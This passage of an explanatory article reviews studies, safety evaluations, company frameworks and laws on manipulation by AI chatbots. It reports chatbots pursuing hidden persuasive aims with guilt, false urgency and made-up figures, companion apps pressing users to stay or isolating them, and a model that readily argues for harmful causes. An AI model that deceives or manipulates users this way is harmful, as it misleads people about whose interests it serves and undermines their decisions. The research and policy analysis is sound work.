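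The version with the list tended to use gentle tactics. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8% of its replies used "pleasure induction" and only 5.1% used guilt. Pleasure induction seems close to Koit and Õim's enticing tactic. In decisions about money, it relied more on diversion, false urgency and made-up information.

Akbulut and colleagues tested hidden aims on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants made decisions about public policy, investments or food supplements. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The model was also instructed to use manipulative cues with one group, and not to deceive or make things up with the other. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

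In the conversations about public policy, another language model found at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of replies when the model writing them was instructed to use the cues, and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden aim. Each person received at least five replies, so even at the lower rate, 1 − 0.912⁵ = 37% of five-reply conversations would include at least one cue if cues occurred independently. The share would be lower if cues clustered in the same conversations.

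The extra cues often made no difference to the outcome. On public policy, both chatbots changed beliefs and produced more signatures than the cards on petitions that participants believed were real. The two chatbots did not differ significantly. On investments, telling the model to manipulate helped only to strengthen views people already leaned toward. On supplements, the same instruction made people more likely to reverse their preference, while the model with only a hidden aim was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

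Some cues may even have backfired. People who heard appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position, while maligning others and creating doubt about a person's surroundings were associated with larger changes in belief. Akbulut and colleagues did not adjust these correlations for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used fear and guilt mostly on people who were already resisting, in which case their resistance would explain the appeals.

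*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations with 1,035 participants, found that beliefs changed by about 16 points on average. This average counts changes in either direction, so it does not measure how far people moved toward the chatbot's aim. Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hiding the aim, because none includes a chatbot that pursued the same aim openly. The bookshop experiment did include one, and hiding the aim made the chatbot less effective. Hidden aims are a problem even if they don't make a chatbot more persuasive, because they take away a reason for users to be careful. Someone who knows that a shop earns more from one fitness tracker has a reason to check the shop's claims about it before buying.

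Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and romance as settings that still need study. People use companion apps for conversation and emotional support, so the action D can be staying in the chat. Suppose a user says goodnight and the app replies that it will be lonely without them. If the app cannot feel lonely, its reply makes the user feel guilty without a basis, which is trickery. It also makes leaving slightly harder emotionally. The user can see the plea but may not think about the company's interest in longer sessions.

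Sabour and colleagues describe a more serious version of this, in which an app encourages a user to withdraw from other people so that the user comes to depend on it and pays for a subscription. Such an app could be pleasant in every conversation, so a test that looks for threats or insults in individual replies would miss it.

### Influence that does good

The same methods can help people. In the emotional scenarios of Sabour and colleagues' experiment, more than twice as many people switched to the best option as to a harmful one after talking to the neutral assistant. In the financial scenarios, about as many switched to a harmful option as to the best one, so the benefit is much less clear. The experiment also had no group without a conversation, so some people might have changed their minds just by thinking again. An assistant without a hidden aim is clearly safer than one with a harmful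 aim, but it isn't necessarily a good adviser.

It can be difficult to avoid influencing someone, for example when giving health advice. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. Both statements are true, and a doctor has to put one first. Some philosophers conclude that choosing the more persuasive wording is not manipulative.

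Some influence on a user's reasoning is unavoidable, but that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to push a rival for a job out of the door. When a risk can be expressed by two equivalent figures, such as survival and death rates, a health chatbot could at least give both and explain that they mean the same thing, which would leave the patient less dependent on the wording.

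Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI persuaded people to reject conspiracy theories, but also research in which it persuaded people to adopt them. They suggest that persuasion based on large amounts of information could leave the public better informed if the information is accurate and people can absorb it. Comparing chatbots with perfect advice would be too strict, since much ordinary political campaigning is selective or misleading.

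Charity is a harder case for definitions based on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues count an outcome as harmful if it goes against the target's self-interest. If self-interest meant only money, every donation would be harmful, because the donor ends up with less. Self-interest makes more sense if it includes what donors care about. Someone who wants to help children and donates after learning what a small gift pays for has acted on their own values. The AI that raised money for Save the Children had instructions to give such facts. If those facts were true, the hidden-influence and trickery accounts give little reason to object to them.

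A good result does not remove the objection to persuading someone with false facts. Susser and colleagues allow that a greater benefit can justify manipulation, but they still count it as a harm to the person's autonomy, meaning the ability to make one's own decisions for one's own reasons. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues instead that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers would have to test whether a technology reduces autonomy. Donors can have a complaint even if they remain autonomous. If a chatbot invents a figure to get a donation, it has misled the donor about what the money will do, even if the charity spends it well.

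## How is manipulation by chatbots tested for and restricted?

Developers can't check a chatbot's replies in advance, so they try to measure how manipulative a model is before releasing it. Some tests count how often a model tries to influence people, others measure whether people's views change, and a few record what people do. A model that looks safe on one kind of test can look worrying on another.

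### Trials with human participants

After each conversation in Google DeepMind's trials, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants two chances to act. One was free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser, and the other cost part of a bonus. British participants, for instance, could give up to £3 to a civic group that campaigned for their side. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, investment funds and food supplements didn't exist.

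The table shows where the results differed significantly among the three groups (two with persuading chatbots and one with one-sided cards).

| Subject | Strengthened a view | Reversed a view | Free action | Action that cost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes (petition) | No (donation) |
| Investments | Yes | Yes | No (financial adviser) | Yes (investing a bonus) |
| Food supplements | Yes | Yes | No (health adviser) | No (buying a trial supply) |

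All six tests of belief found a difference, but only two of the six tests of action did. For supplements, the trial found no clear change in what people did, but a developer who measured only beliefs would have reported an effect.

Even the petition result partly reflects changes of mind, because the petition always matched the view the participant ended up with. Suppose 50 out of 100 people support a policy after reading the cards, 60 out of 100 support it after talking to the chatbot, and 40% of supporters in each group sign. The chatbot group would produce 24 signatures and the card group 20, even though the chatbot did not make supporters more willing to sign.

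On policy and supplements, Indian participants were less likely than others to strengthen their views but more likely to take the free action and to spend money. A trial in Britain alone would therefore be a poor guide to how the same chatbot affects people in India.

Researchers can't ethically let a chatbot try to talk people out of their savings, so they use small bonuses in these trials and debrief every participant. Akbulut and colleagues treat these minor losses as a sign of possible larger ones, but nobody knows how well decisions about £3 predict decisions about £3,000.

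### Simulated users and harmful requests

Trials with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers also have language models play the user. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and another plays a target who has $100. The test records how often the target pays and how much. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, was good at getting the target to pay something because it asked for only two or three dollars, but it collected less in total than some other models. A developer who looked only at the payment rate would overestimate how much money the model could extract.

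The larger problem is that the target has no use for the money, so its payment only simulates agreement. Simulated users can also make a model seem more or less manipulative than it is with real people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in conversations with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently. But in the game by Moore and colleagues, a developer who tested o3 only on the rational bot would have seriously underestimated how well it did against people.

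Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people toward a harmful end at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measured this for subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried in about a quarter of the cases on plainly harmful topics. By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, with no tricks needed to get around its safeguards.

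This test measures attempts, which can fail, so it doesn't show how dangerous a model is. It also reveals little about ordinary persuasion, because a model that refuses to recruit for a terrorist group may still sell a useless supplement if its operator tells it to.

### Company policies

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies it to models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and so could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold to the public, Google has to add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

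The framework also has lower thresholds for significant but not severe risks, such as smaller attacks with biological weapons, but it has no lower threshold for manipulation. A chatbot that sold a useless supplement to thousands of people could therefore do real damage without reaching any of the framework's thresholds, though Google has other policies for less severe risks.

Google also considers what rival models can do. If an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already public, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for the rest.

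Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold. The model was more effective than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The comparison with earlier models is not very reassuring, because those models may already have been persuasive. The comparison with non-AI material is the relevant one, because the April 2026 framework defines additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. Google doesn't say in the summary how large the difference from non-AI material would have to be to count as severe.

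This result is compatible with Kowal and colleagues' finding about the same model. Google measured how well Gemini 3 Pro persuades, while Kowal's team measured what it will argue for when asked. A model can comply with requests to promote almost anything without being more persuasive than its predecessor.

For a newer model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing of manipulation. It also tests whether safeguards stop people from misusing the model for cyberattacks and weapons, but has no such section on manipulation. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the April changes to the framework but criticises its reliance on internal judgment and its limited accountability to outsiders.

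Other developers also assess this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside weapons and cybersecurity. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, include persuasion and manipulation among five main risks from advanced models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities, but the April 2025 revision dropped it. OpenAI explained that the framework covers only a specific kind of severe harm, which persuasion doesn't fit, and that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on rules against using its products to manipulate political views, and on investigating misuse such as covert influence campaigns.

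OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No experiment suggests that a persuasive chatbot could cause close to that much harm on its own. But persuasion can cause harm through small effects across a very large number of conversations, which a threshold designed for single disasters may miss. The revision also ended the framework's requirement to measure persuasion before a release.

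Anthropic's usage policy, which restricts what customers do with its models, banned all campaigning and lobbying content until September 2025. The revised policy allows more political uses but still prohibits deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters for campaigns. It also requires chatbots that serve the public to disclose that they are AI.

Usage rules, unlike Google's threshold, can cover harms far less severe than a catastrophe. But a company can enforce them only if it notices the violation. They also have no effect on an operator who downloads an openly available model and runs it privately.

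### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The main ban applies if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
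4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies even if the system uses no deceptive technique, as long as it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

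The requirement of significant harm excludes most of what the experiments have measured. A chatbot that hides its aim while steering shoppers toward a sponsored book may deceive them, but a disappointing book is unlikely to count as significant harm. A chatbot that used false claims to move someone's pension into a risky fund would be much more likely to meet the requirement. Akbulut and colleagues use a broader definition in their tests, partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

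The third condition would be hard to prove for a particular person. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the chatbot with a hidden aim led about 33 more people per 100 to a harmful financial option than the neutral assistant did, but those people can't be identified from the figures. A regulator could use such a trial as evidence of what a system does in general, but an individual customer would also need evidence about their own case.

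The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the bans in February 2025. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge it. Under the guidelines, a system can break the ban on manipulation even if it learned manipulative techniques in training that its developer did not intend.

The Commission's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models applies earlier, when a company develops and releases a model. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI signed the code, committing to assess manipulation months after it removed persuasion from its own framework.

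### The United States

The United States relies mainly on consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It also doesn't have to prove significant harm, so a chatbot's false claims about a cheap supplement could break American law without breaking Article 5 of the EU AI Act.

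In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

States have concentrated on disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned operators from using a bot to sell something or influence a vote if they intend to mislead people about whether it is a bot. An operator can comply by telling people they are talking to a bot, without saying what the bot has been told to achieve.

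California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must disclose that the companion is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier draft also restricted reward schemes that encourage compulsive use, but legislators removed that provision. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to remind users regularly that a companion is not human.

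These laws would do little to stop a companion app from making users feel guilty about leaving, since people can feel guilty even when they know the app is software.

### Do the remedies work?

Labels disclosing the use of AI are the most common legal remedy, but they don't seem to make AI much less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages about public policy, with or without a label saying that AI wrote them. Most people believed the labels, but the messages were about equally persuasive either way. The experiment used single messages and measured attitudes, so it doesn't directly test a label on a conversation that ends with a request for money.

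The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues tested disclosure of the aim more directly, and the warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Requiring disclosure would cost honest sellers little, since the chatbot that hid its aim sold fewer sponsored books. The best argument for disclosure is that people are entitled to know whose interests a chatbot serves, even if most of them make the same choice.

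In the experiment with debaters by Hackenburg and colleagues, limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages removed roughly 30% of its effect on attitudes. Nobody has tested whether such limits also reduce donations or signatures. They would be unpopular, because someone who wanted help with a tax form would also have to wait a minute and a half for each short reply.

A regulator could apply the limits only to chatbots that campaign or sell, but it would then have to decide when a conversation becomes persuasion, which is difficult if a general-purpose assistant mentions a product in passing.

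Accuracy requirements seem to work best against false claims. Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans. The model could increase belief about as well as reduce it, but became much worse at increasing it when told to use only accurate information. An accuracy rule would do less to restrain a chatbot that has many true facts to support its case. It would also allow selective arguments, such as listing a fund's best years and omitting its worst.

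An instruction to be accurate is also hard to enforce. Models still make mistakes when given one, and an operator who profits from a false claim has no reason to include it. A regulator would have to check samples of real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

Most evidence on training users to resist manipulation comes from outside chatbot research. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short videos about manipulative techniques as advertisements on YouTube, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising such techniques. Recognising a technique may not be enough to resist it. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, the chatbot that aroused more suspicion still led about as many people to harmful financial choices as the less suspected one. Researchers could test training directly by teaching one of two groups how chatbots can steer a purchase, having both groups shop with such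 a chatbot a few weeks later, and comparing what they buy with their own money.
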